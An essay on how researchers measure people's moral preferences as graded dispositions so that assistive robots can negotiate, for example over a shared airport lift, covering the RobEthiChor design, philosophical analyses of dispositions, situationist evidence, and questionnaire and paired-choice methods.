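# Measuring people's ethical preferences and turning them into negotiation rules for machines

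## The task and the ideas it rests on

Ethics-based negotiation is a form of automated negotiation in which software agents settle a conflict by weighing the moral preferences of the people they act for. Most negotiating software bargains over prices, but these agents need a measure of moral preferences, such as how strongly a person believes that the injured should go before the elderly. Someone has to measure these preferences before the agents can negotiate. Measuring them draws on psychology and decision theory, and the negotiation itself uses computer science. Researchers at the University of L'Aquila and the Gran Sasso Science Institute, both in L'Aquila, Italy, have done much of the work connecting the two.

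*RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2025), a design for robots that negotiate in this way, describes two assistive robots that meet at an airport lift. Each robot is taking a passenger in a wheelchair to a departure gate, and the lift has room for only one wheelchair and its robot. Alice is an athlete with an injured leg, and Bob is elderly. Both have used a phone app to record their moral priorities and present condition. Bob's robot first claims the lift because of his age. Alice's robot refuses because her profile gives more weight to her injury, and it claims the lift on that basis. Bob's robot refuses in turn and adds that his gate has changed and his flight is about to board. Alice's robot then gives way because she cares a good deal about people in an emergency. In a hospital corridor, the outcome is reversed because Bob holds different priorities there.

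Memon and colleagues argue that Alice and Bob can't always talk to each other. They may share no language, be too unwell or too shy, or, in the case of driverless cars, be sitting in separate vehicles. Meetings like theirs would not be rare. The paper cites industry figures showing that between 1.2 and 2.4 per cent of passengers at major airports request special assistance, and that 54 per cent of those need a wheelchair from the entrance to the gate.

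A designer who wants robots to behave like this needs a measured profile of each user, a formal representation of that profile that a program can use, and a negotiation rule that turns it into offers, acceptances and refusals. These three pieces depend on one another. If the rule adds up numbers, the questions put to Alice must produce numbers that can meaningfully be added. A ranking of injured people above elderly people does not provide such numbers. Memon and colleagues work on the representation and the rule, and explicitly leave creating the profiles to others.

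### The vocabulary

A *preference* is a ranking of one outcome above another. Alice would like to reach her gate without standing around on a bad leg, but she thinks someone about to miss a flight should go ahead of her. That belief is a moral preference, and acting on it can leave her worse off.

*Utility* is a number assigned to an outcome so that preferred outcomes receive higher numbers. A higher utility does not necessarily mean that the person is happier. If Alice, all things considered, would rather Bob went first, then "Bob goes first" gets the higher number, even though she has to wait. In ethics-based negotiation, a robot that gives up the lift may therefore have served its user well, whereas in commercial negotiation an agent that gives away goods for nothing has failed.

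Memon and colleagues record Alice's *dispositions* because listing every outcome she might meet would be impractical. A disposition, a term they take from philosophy, is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. They illustrate it with water, which freezes in the cold and turns to vapour in the heat. Similarly, Alice's disposition to give precedence to injured people shows only when someone is injured. She gives each disposition a *grade*, from 1 to 5 in the experiments, to show how strongly she holds it, and the grade may differ between an airport and a hospital. Her dispositions and their grades for each context make up her *ethical profile*.

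*Context* means the facts about the situation, such as the place and the time, that decide which set of grades applies. For Alice, the robot stores an airport, a flight at 20:30 and gate 11. *User status* means the person's current condition, which the robot stores as a list of yes-or-no entries: injured, yes; elderly, no; boarding emergency, no. Status then activates particular dispositions within the set that context selected, and it is also the information that one robot discloses to another.

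An *offer* is a proposal from one agent to another, here a claim to the lift together with the conditions that support it. The robot that receives an offer uses an *acceptance rule* to decide whether to accept it. In RobEthiChor, the receiving robot uses its own user's grades to score both the conditions the other side has disclosed and its own user's conditions, and accepts only if the other side's total is higher. Alice's robot therefore uses her profile to score both Bob's age and her own leg, and Bob's profile never leaves his robot. The two robots take turns proposing and refusing, which is called an *alternating-offers protocol*. If both run out of conditions to disclose and neither has accepted, a *fallback rule* decides who gets the lift. Memon and colleagues suggest first come, first served.

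### One morality for all machines, or each user's own

Alice's robot must obey safety rules and airport regulations whatever her profile contains, and her grades affect only the choices those rules leave open. The L'Aquila researchers take their terms for this division from the philosopher Luciano Floridi.

In *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital*, Floridi (2018) divides the ethics of digital technology into hard and soft. Hard ethics is the moral reasoning that makes or shapes the law. His examples are its role in dismantling apartheid and in Iceland's legislation on equal pay for women and men. Soft ethics covers the same moral ground but concerns what an actor ought to do beyond what existing regulation requires, without trying to change the rules or get round them. Floridi compares the law to the rules of a game, which determine which moves are legal but not which are good.

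The engineers changed the meanings of "hard ethics" and "soft ethics" when they borrowed the terms. Floridi was thinking mainly of companies and governments, and hoped that soft ethics would lead to good corporate citizenship. The L'Aquila group applies soft ethics to what a private person wants from a robot. It also uses "hard ethics" to mean the rules themselves, whereas Floridi meant the making of rules. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) describes hard ethics as the non-negotiable constraints imposed by law, regulation and safety requirements. In this engineering sense, hard ethics means the moral rules fixed by law, regulation and accepted norms, which every system must obey whoever its user is. Soft ethics means the moral choices left to the individual once the system has satisfied law and hard ethics.

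Floridi thought soft ethics was appropriate only where the law was already morally sound, which for him meant above all the European Union. He named other countries, including the United States, where people would first need to use hard ethics to improve the law. The engineering version of soft ethics tends to omit this condition. If a robot treats local law as a fixed boundary, it also adopts that law's faults.

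The boundary between hard and soft ethics is less clear than the definitions suggest. Memon and colleagues class the first-come-first-served fallback as hard ethics, but they point to no law that allocates lifts this way. In *The Challenge of Human Dignity in the Era of Autonomous Systems* (2021), Paola Inverardi, the software engineer whose argument started this line of research, calls much the same ordering rule the system's default soft ethics. Her reading seems better, because somebody at the manufacturer or the airport chose the rule. The default will decide many cases, since between a fifth and a little over a quarter of encounters in Memon and colleagues' robot trials ended without agreement.

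A more basic question is whether machines should follow their users' morals at all. Much of the earlier work in machine ethics left the decision to the designer. Some researchers, for instance, built robots that simulate the consequences of each possible action and choose among them by a version of Asimov's laws of robotics. Autili and colleagues object that such designs assume moral expectations are stable, similar from person to person, and foreseeable before the machine is switched on. But if all machines follow a single morality, inspectors can examine it once for all of them, and nobody can gain an advantage over others by choosing a selfish setting. In a lecture in Pisa, Inverardi (2021) presented the case of driverless cars as an open dispute, in which Gogoll and Müller argue for a mandatory ethics setting and Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor argue for an "ethical knob" that lets passengers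 choose.

Inverardi's own argument for the user starts with an everyday example, in which software manages a queue and serves people strictly in order of arrival. Its developers meant this to be fair, but a man who wants to give his place to an older woman cannot, even though no law forbids it and nobody else in the queue need lose by it. Inverardi thinks digital systems have made many processes more rigid than the law requires, which takes away the space people have to act on their own morals. She also thinks people have got used to hearing that something would be possible if only the system allowed it.

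Her next example is set in a car park. Two driverless rental cars, A and B, want the same space, and by default the closer car, A, takes it. The passenger in B is in weak health and is willing to disclose this. The passenger in A is disposed to be generous to people in weak health, so A leaves the space to B. Because the cars are rented, any setting stored in them belongs to the manufacturer or the hire company, so passengers have to bring their own moral preferences with them. Inverardi writes that producers can guarantee compliance with hard ethics, but that it remains unclear who looks after each individual's values.

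The examples make a good case that people lose something when a machine applies one fixed rule to everybody. Whether a list of graded dispositions can restore what they lose is a separate, empirical question.

### From the software exoskeleton to negotiating robots

In *A Software Exoskeleton to Protect and Support Citizen's Ethics and Privacy*, the L'Aquila group (Autili, Di Ruscio and colleagues, 2019) objected that digital systems increasingly make decisions on people's behalf without consulting them. They proposed giving each user her own protective layer of software, the exoskeleton, which mediates between her and the digital world according to her ethical preferences. The EXOSOUL project, which set out to build it, brought together philosophers, psychologists, sociologists, legal scholars and software engineers.

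In her Pisa lecture, Inverardi presented the exoskeleton as a layer between the user, who brings soft ethics, and autonomous systems, which embody hard ethics. The unsolved problems she listed included how to express a user's preferences, what protocols machines would use to interact with the exoskeleton, and how to bridge the gap between having ethical preferences and making an actual decision. Her colleagues in EXOSOUL used questionnaires to work on the first problem.

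*Don't You Agree with My Ethics? Let's Negotiate!*, a short paper by Memon, Scoccia and colleagues (2023), introduced negotiation. In its example, two driverless cars, each carrying a passenger with an emergency, compete for the nearest parking space at a hospital. The paper defines an ethical profile as a list of principles ranked by importance, with no numbers attached. A car accepts the offer that best protects its passenger's most important principles. If the cars find no acceptable offer, they fall back on hard ethics alone.

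The paper leaves open how a car should decide what "best protects" means. For example, one offer might violate only the passenger's most important principle, while a rival offer violates the two ranked just below it. A car that puts the most important principle first will choose the rival offer. A car that tries to keep as many principles intact as possible will choose the offer that violates the top one. The paper mentions both tactics and a third, which allows a car to violate a principle only after it has violated every less important one. Which tactic the passenger would endorse depends on how much more she cares about the top principle than about the others, but she has only ranked them. The authors had not yet built the system.

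RobEthiChor, two years later, replaced the bare ranking with grades and ran on a pair of real robots. Its introduction still describes quantifying users' ethical preferences, and formalising negotiation rules based on them, as a key remaining challenge. The journal version, by Memon, Filippone and colleagues (2026), keeps the sentence. RobEthiChor responds to the challenge by grading short verbal descriptions of dispositions, because the work needed something that a program could calculate with and a user could understand. The paper describes this as neither a generalisable method nor a contribution in its own right.

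In February 2026, Autili and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the RobEthiChor paper, published an agenda that asks how to specify ethical preferences so that they keep their moral meaning and a computer can still handle them. They also want negotiation that deals with unlike values, such as privacy and sustainability, without combining them into a single utility function, whereas RobEthiChor's acceptance rule combines its grades into one total. They propose no concrete solution. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (June 2026) adds that the lift negotiation handles only two users at a time. Seven years after the exoskeleton paper, researchers have a working procedure for using the numbers but have not settled what the numbers should be.

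### What a solution has to pass

To fill this gap, a method would have to pass five tests, most of which appear in some form in Autili and colleagues' research questions.

If a program adds Alice's 2 for one disposition to her 3 for another and treats the sum as equal to a 5, it assumes that two moderate claims together match one very strong claim. Alice graded each disposition separately and may not agree. Whether adding such grades is valid at all depends on the type of scale they form.

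Alice also has to recognise the result as her own. The published evidence does not show that a real user would. To test RobEthiChor, the researchers invented ten people, wrote their profiles, worked out by hand how each encounter should end, and found that the robots matched the expected outcome every time. This is good evidence that the software follows the grades, but no real user supplied any, so the test does not show that the grades reflect anyone's morals. Memon and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and plan studies with users.

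People will also meet situations that nobody asked them about. Inverardi observed in her lecture that the actions available in a given domain are finite but the contexts are potentially infinite, and that designers in practice reduce the contexts to a manageable number. If a person has graded her dispositions only for airports and hospitals, her robot must either extrapolate or ask her when she goes to a ferry terminal. Memon and colleagues hope to predict behaviour from similar contexts, which is reasonable if somebody can say which contexts are similar in morally relevant ways.

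A method must also work when people misreport. Passengers in the airport scenario select their own status conditions in the app. Bob's robot can check his boarding time against his flight details, but it has no similar way to check a claim of anxiety in crowds. Inverardi likens the disclosure in her parking example to the "baby on board" signs that drivers already display, which anyone can buy. Passengers can also misreport their grades, and one who understates her sympathy for others will give way less often.

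Finally, the outcome has to stay within the law, whatever the profile contains. Someone may sincerely believe that passengers of his own religion should go first, but a robot in a public airport should not act on that belief. The software either bars such dispositions from the profile or blocks the resulting agreement before the robots carry it out. Autili and colleagues also ask for a record of which preferences, constraints and circumstances led to each decision, so that a regulator can check afterwards that the system kept to the rules.

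## Choosing what to measure: values, principles or dispositions

Before anyone can question Alice, a designer has to decide what to ask about. Psychologists already have widely used questionnaires for personal values and moral foundations, and loading one of those scores into her robot would save work. Donati, Gozzano and colleagues (2026) review these questionnaires in *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world* and choose dispositions instead. Their reasons are partly philosophical. A more practical test is what the robot could do with each kind of score when the lift doors open.

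### Values, foundations and theories at the lift

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz treats values as broad motivations for action. His 1992 theory lists ten, including benevolence, conformity, self-direction and hedonism, and a 2012 revision lists nineteen. A person's scores show how much each value matters to them.

Suppose Alice and another passenger, Carla, both have an injured leg and both score near the top for benevolence. Alice thinks an injured person should go before an elderly one, and Carla thinks the reverse. If each meets Bob, who is elderly, Alice's robot should claim the lift and Carla's should give it up. A robot that has only the benevolence score must treat the two women alike, so it will make the wrong choice for one of them. Measuring benevolence more finely would not help, because Alice and Carla care equally about other people's welfare but disagree about whose need comes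 first. Schwartz's theory limits benevolence to people one knows and treats concern for strangers as a separate value, universalism, but Alice and Carla could have the same universalism score too.

A designer could close the gap by adding a rule, for instance that anyone above a certain benevolence score gives way to the elderly. But that rule would decide the case by the designer's morality, which the approach was meant to avoid.

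Donati and colleagues object to Schwartz's theory on other grounds. They say that many of its terms imply approval, so that people assume benevolence is good and its absence bad, and that it confuses the values people adopt with the actions they take to comply with them. The first objection seems weaker, since a robot could still use an approving term if the answers predicted what its user wanted. The gap between values and actions is the main obstacle at the lift.

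Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed, has a similar problem. It originally had five foundations: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. Respondents to its questionnaire rate how relevant various considerations are to their moral judgments and how far they agree with particular moral statements. In 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues split fairness into equality and proportionality. At a lift, someone who cares about equality may want everybody to wait their turn, while someone who cares about proportionality may think that a passenger who paid for priority service has earned it. The older questionnaire could give both people the same fairness score. The care foundation still covers the injured and the elderly together, so it can't separate Alice from Carla either.

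Another option is to measure how far a person follows an ethical theory, for example whether she judges actions by their consequences or by rules. This at least gives the robot a method for deciding. If Alice is a consequentialist, her robot should compare a few more minutes on a bad leg with the risk that Bob misses his flight. But the robot also needs a measure of how bad Alice thinks each outcome is, and two consequentialists can disagree about that.

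The L'Aquila researchers use a version of this idea to record people's reasons. In their model, a person decides what she would do in a scenario and then rates four principles from 1 to 5: consequences for others, consequences for herself, social norms, and her own experience. Donati and colleagues chose the four to cover both consequentialism and rule-based ethics without favouring either. An earlier paper, *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (Donati, Assadi and colleagues, 2024), proposed sorting scenarios by which of four similar principles they test. That gives 2⁴ = 16 categories, and a preference found in one scenario would apply to every other scenario in its category. In one scenario, a post office's queuing machine has broken down and a clerk is writing out numbers by hand. This tests concern for others, as the lift presumably does, so by this reasoning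 a traveller who would stop to help the clerk should also give up the lift, whoever is asking for it. The categories raise the same difficulty as benevolence did. In the 2026 paper, the researchers accept that the principles may be too coarse to describe a situation, and add facts about the setting.

A disposition such as "give precedence to injured people" avoids the gap because it already names the circumstance and the action. Alice's grades for the dispositions about injured and elderly people let her robot distinguish her preferences from Carla's. However, measuring dispositions takes many questions. Memon and colleagues needed 17 dispositions and 27 conditions that could activate them for tests in just two places, an airport and a hospital.

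### Stimulus and manifestation

Philosophers have argued about dispositions for a century, mostly using glasses and electrical wires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out the usual starting point. A disposition has a *stimulus*, such as a blow, and a *manifestation*, such as breaking. A glass can be fragile for its whole life without ever breaking, so the disposition concerns what would happen and need never show in what does. The *simple conditional analysis* puts this as a definition:

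An object is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M if it were the case that C.

Here C is the stimulus and M is the manifestation. For Alice, C is meeting an injured person who wants the same lift, and M is letting that person go first.

Donati and colleagues adopt a version of this analysis and write it as D(x) ↔ (S(x) → M(x)). They mean that x has disposition D exactly when x would show the manifestation M if x met the stimulus S. Their prose makes the "would" clear, but a programmer could mistake the arrow for the "if S then M" of ordinary logic, which is true whenever S is false. A program that used this reading would credit every traveller who had never met an injured person with a disposition to give way to the injured.

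The simple analysis also faces three families of counterexample, all of which have counterparts at the airport.

A *fink* changes the disposition at the moment of the stimulus. The standard example is a dead wire connected to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would conduct if touched, yet it is dead. The device can also work in reverse and make a live wire go dead just before contact. A traveller who is generous until somebody asks her to be resembles the wire with the reversed device.

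A *mask* blocks a disposition's effect without removing the disposition, as packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking. Donati and colleagues describe a kind person who reacts with frustration or detachment in a stressful and unsupportive workplace.

A *mimicker* produces the manifestation without the disposition. In an example from the philosopher David Lewis, striking a sturdy styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound, and a man who hates styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile. At the airport, a selfish passenger may wave an injured man into the lift because she has seen her employer in the queue.

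In these cases, a machine that learnt its user's morals by watching her would record the mimicked generosity as real and miss the masked kindness.

The most common reply is to add conditions to the stimulus. The glass is disposed to break when struck *without packing material*, and Carla is disposed to give way when she is *calm and not in a hurry*. Donati and colleagues assume that the stimulus already includes every relevant enabling condition, and cite the philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman. But Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, reject this strategy, as Vetter (2011) explains in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*. Their counterexample is a sturdy concrete block that breaks only if it lands on one particular corner at exactly the right angle and force. However precisely someone describes a typical drop, it might be the one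 that breaks the block, even though the block isn't fragile. Conversely, a crystal glass can survive one freak drop and still be fragile. Similarly, a selfish man might act generously in one very specific situation without being a generous person.

Manley and Wasserman propose instead that something is disposed to M when C if it would M in a suitable proportion of the specific cases in which C holds. Their account also allows for degrees, since one glass is more fragile than another if it would break in more of the cases. Vetter points out that a single conditional cannot do this, because "it would break if dropped" is true only if the object breaks in all of the most similar possible situations, and "all" does not come in degrees. She refines the account by counting complete individual cases, down to how the chance event turned out, because a plate with a 99 per cent probability of breaking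 in every kind of drop is surely fragile, even though no kind of drop guarantees that it breaks. In later work she drops the stimulus from the definition, so that being fragile is a matter of how readily a thing *can* break.

Donati and colleagues hold that dispositions come in degrees, since some people are more courageous than others, but the analysis they adopt for the L'Aquila model is all-or-nothing. The proportional account would suit them better, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there are infinitely many possible cases, and nobody has a principled way to weigh them. A designer could avoid this problem by using a fixed list of, say, twenty airport encounters. If Carla would give way in twelve, her score is 60 per cent. A list with more encounters in which she is late would give her a lower score, so whoever writes the list partly decides the result.

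Philosophers still disagree about how to analyse dispositions. Gebharter (2021), in *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions*, concludes that no conditional account yet deals with all the counterexamples satisfactorily, and uses causal networks instead. Friend, in *Structural Equations and Analysis of Dispositions*, similarly uses equations that state how each factor depends on others. A lift negotiation can work even if neither proposal is right, but the designer has to decide whether stress or hurry belongs in the profile, as part of what Carla is like, or whether the robot should ignore it as interference.

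### Three readings of one grade

Memon and colleagues explain what a grade means in three ways. They first describe it as the importance that users attribute to a disposition, and in the same sentence they define importance as the user's willingness to behave in a certain way. Later, in the formal definition of a profile, the function that assigns the grades determines how likely a disposition is to manifest in a context. For some people the numbers for importance, willingness and likelihood would be similar, but they need not be.

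For example, Elena, a retired nurse who is anxious in crowds, might grade the importance of letting injured people go first at 5 because she believes hardly anything matters more. She says she would let an injured person ahead only if the next lift came soon, so her willingness is 3. Her likelihood is 1, because she gave way on only two of her last ten trips, although an injured passenger was in the queue each time. In a crowd, she looks at the floor and hurries.

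Now an injured stranger's robot claims the lift. Elena's robot gives way only if the stranger's condition scores higher than her own. If her own condition scores 2, the robot gives way on the importance reading (5 against 2) and the willingness reading (3 against 2), but keeps the lift on the likelihood reading (1 against 2). If her own condition scores 4, it gives way only on the importance reading. Even though Elena answers honestly, whether the stranger gets the lift depends on which question the app uses.

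The likelihood reading fits the philosophy best, because it turns Manley and Wasserman's proportion of cases into a five-point score. It is also the least attractive basis for negotiating on somebody's behalf, though it might be useful for predicting their behaviour. Elena is not proud of hurrying past injured people, and a robot that copied her record would repeat that failing for her.

Willingness looks more promising, because it takes account of what Alice gives up by letting others go first. But RobEthiChor uses each grade in two ways. The 3 that Alice gives to letting injured people go first also measures the strength of her own claim when she is injured. This makes sense if the number expresses how good a reason an injury gives anybody to go first, but little sense if it expresses her willingness to stand aside for others. Plenty of people would always let an injured stranger pass but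 would be embarrassed to ask for the same favour, and a single willingness grade cannot represent both attitudes.

In practice, the researchers seem to have worked with importance. They wrote short character cards for the invented passengers in their tests, and Alice's card lists who she believes should get support first, including people with medical needs and unaccompanied minors. It doesn't record how often she has stood aside. If the rule needs importance, the app should ask about it directly, with a question such as "How strong a claim to go first does an injury give a person at an airport, whether that person is you or a stranger?" A designer who prefers willingness would need to measure separately how hard users want to press their own case.

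### Whether people are consistent enough

All of this assumes that there is something stable to measure. Donati and colleagues explicitly assume that people behave consistently in similar scenarios, so that a helpful person helps wherever somebody needs help, but they acknowledge that this assumption may fail. When a helpful person acts selfishly, Donati and colleagues presume that some interfering factor kept the disposition from showing.

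If we presume that interference explains every selfish act by a supposedly helpful person, no behaviour could ever show that she isn't helpful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same worry about fragile objects. Saying that a glass would break if struck, other things being equal, risks meaning only that it would break except when it wouldn't.

*Situationists* doubt that steady traits exist. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris argued that small features of a situation predict people's behaviour better than their character does, and that ordinary talk of honest or compassionate people is therefore largely mistaken. In a 1973 experiment they rely on, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students across a campus, past a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students told to hurry, 10 per cent offered help, compared with 63 per cent of those with time to spare.

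Correlational studies gave similar results. In 1929 Theodore Newcomb published a study of how extraverted 51 boys were in 21 situations at a summer camp. A boy's behaviour in one situation was a poor guide to his behaviour in another. When the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed research of this kind in 1968, the typical correlation between single behaviours in different situations was between 0.1 and 0.3. Squaring those figures shows that people's behaviour in one situation accounts for between 1 and 9 per cent of the differences between them in another.

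The main reply is that researchers should look at patterns across many acts rather than at single acts. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, collected reports from 42 people on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions, about 84 per person. Single responses were rarely very consistent, but people's average levels tended to be stable over time and consistent across situations. William Fleeson built a theory of traits on the same pattern. In the kind of study he uses, people carry a handheld device for a few weeks and rate their current behaviour several times a day, from 1 to 7, on traits such as extraversion and agreeableness. Each person's ratings vary widely, but the centre of their distribution stays much the same from week to week. Fleeson treats the trait as the whole distribution.

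Both findings can be true because averaging over many occasions largely cancels out chance influences and leaves a weak but persistent tendency. If behaviour on single occasions correlates at r, the Spearman–Brown formula from test theory predicts that averages over k occasions will correlate at kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r at 0.2, averages over 10 occasions correlate at about 0.71, and averages over 84 occasions at about 0.95.

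A stable average is of limited help to a robot that has to decide what to do in a particular encounter with a particular stranger. Suppose Carla reliably gives way on 60 per cent of occasions. A robot that always gave way on her behalf would match what she would have done only six times in ten.

Mischel himself, with Yuichi Shoda, offered an answer that suits the robot better. They argued that much of the variation in a person's behaviour between situations follows a stable pattern and isn't noise. One person is consistently friendly with colleagues and curt with her family, while another is the reverse. Mischel and Shoda call such a pattern an *if–then signature*, meaning that a person does X in situation A but Y in situation B. Part of their evidence came from a summer camp for children with behavioural difficulties, where observers recorded how 84 children reacted to five kinds of event,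 such as a peer's teasing or an adult's praise. Two children could be equally aggressive on average, but one mainly when peers provoked him and the other mainly when adults warned him, and these differences tended to recur.

A profile with separate grades for each context has the same form as an if–then signature. Doris's position is also compatible with such a profile, since he rejected broad traits such as courage but allowed narrow ones, such as courage at sea among friends. The evidence therefore counts against giving Alice one score for helpfulness and lends some support to asking her specifically about injured people at airports. The support is indirect because these studies measured moods, sociability and aggression, not whom people would let into a lift.

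How much situationism matters also depends on what the grade means. It matters most for the likelihood reading, which is a claim about behaviour. Several of Darley and Batson's students were on their way to give a talk on the Good Samaritan, and those who hurried past a stranger in trouble may still have believed that one should stop. Retest studies of moral judgement address the separate question of whether people give the same answers when asked again.

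### What speaks for each choice

Graded dispositions are the best of these candidates for a robot that must settle who takes the lift, provided that the grade means importance and the question makes that clear. They are the only ones that connect a particular need with a particular action. A user can read "give precedence to injured people" and object to the grade beside it, but she would find it much harder to check whether a score for universalism would make her robot do the right thing.

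Values and moral foundations are more useful than dispositions when a user hasn't been asked about a particular situation. Seventeen dispositions in two places already require up to 34 grades, and ten places would require up to 170, far more than most passengers would fill in. A value questionnaire takes one sitting and applies everywhere, so it makes sense to use it to set provisional grades in a place that is new to the user, which she can then correct. That would require data from real users on how values relate to specific priorities.

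The L'Aquila principles are useful for a different purpose, because a user's reasons can help a designer work out which new facts should change her answer. Donati and colleagues describe a private park with ripe fruit on the trees, an open gate and nobody around, and ask whether the user would take some. They then add fallen fruit on the ground, a sign that nobody is harvesting it, and suggest that some people would now say yes instead of no. Someone who refused because taking the fruit might deprive others may now see no harm in it, while someone who refused out of respect for the owner's property may still refuse.

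Records of behaviour are best used to check the grades people give. If Elena's grade for injured people is 5 but she gives way to them on only two of ten trips, the app can reasonably ask her about the difference. Only she can decide whether to lower the grade or keep it because she wants a robot that does better than she does in a crowd.

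## Asking people: questionnaires, scenarios, paired choices and conversation

The simplest procedure is to let Alice set the grades herself. In the app, she grades each listed disposition for each place, which takes 34 grades in the RobEthiChor tests. The designer has little left to do because Alice's answers are already in the form that the negotiation rule uses, and she can see exactly what she has told her robot.

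Nothing limits how many high grades Alice can give. She may give a 5 to injured people, elderly people and unaccompanied children because all of them seem to deserve help, and her robot then can't choose between them. Spreading the grades out doesn't fully solve this, because with 17 dispositions and five grades, at least four dispositions must share a grade. Researchers who use value questionnaires can partly correct for generous raters. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), which compares people's scores on a 40-item value questionnaire with their choices in everyday scenarios, subtracts each person's average rating from each of their ratings. A 4 then counts as high only if it comes from somebody who usually gives less. This makes Alice's ratings comparable with those of stricter raters, but any dispositions she graded equally remain tied.

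People also state general rules that they don't follow when they judge a specific case. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) asked participants to write down which email addresses a website should accept. One wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. Alice could easily do the same. She might grade injured people at 5 while picturing a broken leg, then not want to apply that grade to a man with a sprained wrist.

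### Sorting users into groups

The EXOSOUL researchers first hoped to spare users the grading. If people fall into a few moral types, a short questionnaire could identify a user's type and the software could load the preferences typical of it. In *Exosoul*, Alfieri, Inverardi and colleagues (2022) tried this with 330 students at the University of L'Aquila, aged 18 to 35.

The questionnaire combined 51 items from existing tests and took about 15 minutes. Ten items measured idealism, here meaning a commitment to avoiding harm to others, and relativism, the belief that right and wrong vary with the situation. Twenty covered two personality traits, honesty/humility and conscientiousness, and eight covered Machiavellianism and narcissism. Three measured normativism, a worldview in which values come from external norms. The other ten asked how often the students did certain things online, such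 as using a friend's photo without permission, running unlicensed software or reading a website's privacy policy.

After removing 13 outliers, the researchers used cluster analysis, which groups people with similar scores. The analysis suggested two groups, which they named "virtuous" (210 students) and "opportunist" (107). The virtuous students scored higher on idealism, honesty/humility and conscientiousness, and lower on relativism, Machiavellianism and narcissism. The researchers also tried four groups, to match the four moral philosophies in the theory behind the idealism and relativism scales.

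A further analysis assigned 98.7 per cent of the students to the correct one of the two groups, but it used the same seven scores that had defined the groups, so the high figure is weak evidence that the groups are distinct. The silhouette value is more informative. It is close to 1 when groups are well separated and close to 0 when they overlap, and it was 0.3 for two groups and 0.2 for four. The paper calls both values acceptable, but values this low suggest that the students differed by degree and did not fall into distinct types.

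The opportunists reported more privacy violations and copyright infringements than the virtuous students, and less caution. All three differences were statistically significant, but none was large. The published test statistics imply that a student's group accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in privacy violations, 9 per cent in copyright infringements and 2 per cent in caution. Dividing the students into four groups explained no more of the variation in privacy violations or copyright infringements. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen opportunist would report more privacy violations than a randomly chosen virtuous student about two times in three. These results all rely on what students said about themselves in the same questionnaire, since nobody observed what they did online.

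The group soon gave up the approach. Alfieri, Donati and colleagues (2023) explain in *Ethical Preferences in the Digital World* that they did so mainly because it predicted poorly, but also because labelling users meant judging them. They were right to drop it, since even a perfect sorting would not have settled the lift example, for the same reason that a benevolence score does not.

### Everyday dilemmas with reasons

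The replacement questionnaire asks about situations, using thirteen short dilemmas, some online and some offline, including the broken queuing machine at the post office and the unguarded fruit trees. For each dilemma, the user answers yes or no to a proposed action and then rates four principles, which are an earlier version of the L'Aquila principles with respect for the law in place of social norms. This gives five answers per dilemma, or 65 in total.

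Alfieri and colleagues gave a trial version to 122 people. More than a quarter gave up, and the 88 who finished took 26 minutes on average, or two minutes per dilemma.

The trial was meant to check whether the dilemmas brought out the reasons they were designed to bring out. In one, the user learns of a lie that damages the reputation of someone she knows, and has to decide whether to tell that person. Fourteen of the 88 people would not. They rated consequences to themselves 4.36 on average, which the authors take as a sign that the dilemma worked, but they rated their personal experiences slightly higher, at 4.43. In the fruit dilemma, 76 people would not take any fruit, and respect for the law averaged 4.04, personal experiences 4.01 and consequences for themselves 3.76. These ratings are too close to show which reason decided the matter.

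The personal experience rating averaged above 4 in every example the paper reports, including both among people who would pass on the news of the lie and among those who wouldn't. The authors accept that they learn little from a rating that is high whatever people decide. They propose replacing it with two ratings, one for how satisfied a person is with her choice and one for how the choice makes her look to others. The 2026 version of the model still uses a single rating for personal experience.

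Several of the yes-or-no questions have a similar weakness. For example, 83 of the 88 said they would not secretly raise their own exam grades online if they were fairly sure of not being caught. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, it reveals little about any one person. In information theory, a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly yields one bit of information per answer, while this one yields about 0.3. The test questions that Li and colleagues used in their own experiments averaged 0.77 bits. A designer who wants to tell users apart should pilot the dilemmas and drop those on which almost everyone agrees.

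Asking about dilemmas is also slow. *Knowing But Not Doing* estimates that a researcher needs 107 scenario answers from each person to measure, at the paper's target precision, how often that person's choices favour each of ten broad values. At 24 seconds an answer, the average in the EXOSOUL trial, that would take about 43 minutes. Few passengers would do this before a flight, so dilemmas suit a small number of well-chosen cases, where the reasons can help apply an answer to a new situation.

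### Choosing between two people

In a paired choice, a participant sees two cases and picks which should come first. In one pair from a study of kidney allocation, both patients would gain 25 years of life from a transplant. Patient A has waited five years and has three elderly dependents. Patient B has waited one year, has no dependents and works longer hours.

At the airport, the app could show Alice an injured passenger and an elderly one and ask who should take the lift. She can't favour both, so this method prevents the ties that direct grading allows. Because both passengers are strangers, her choice reflects how strong she thinks each claim is, not how much she minds waiting. This is the importance reading of a grade, which suits RobEthiChor's rule best. A program can then fit a weight for each condition to the resulting list of choices.

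Paired choices require many questions. Seventeen dispositions form 136 possible pairs, or 272 across two places. Careful ordering reduces the number, since someone who puts the injured before the elderly, and the elderly before people with heavy luggage, would presumably also put the injured before people with heavy luggage. Even so, no method can guarantee a complete ranking of 17 items in fewer than 49 comparisons.

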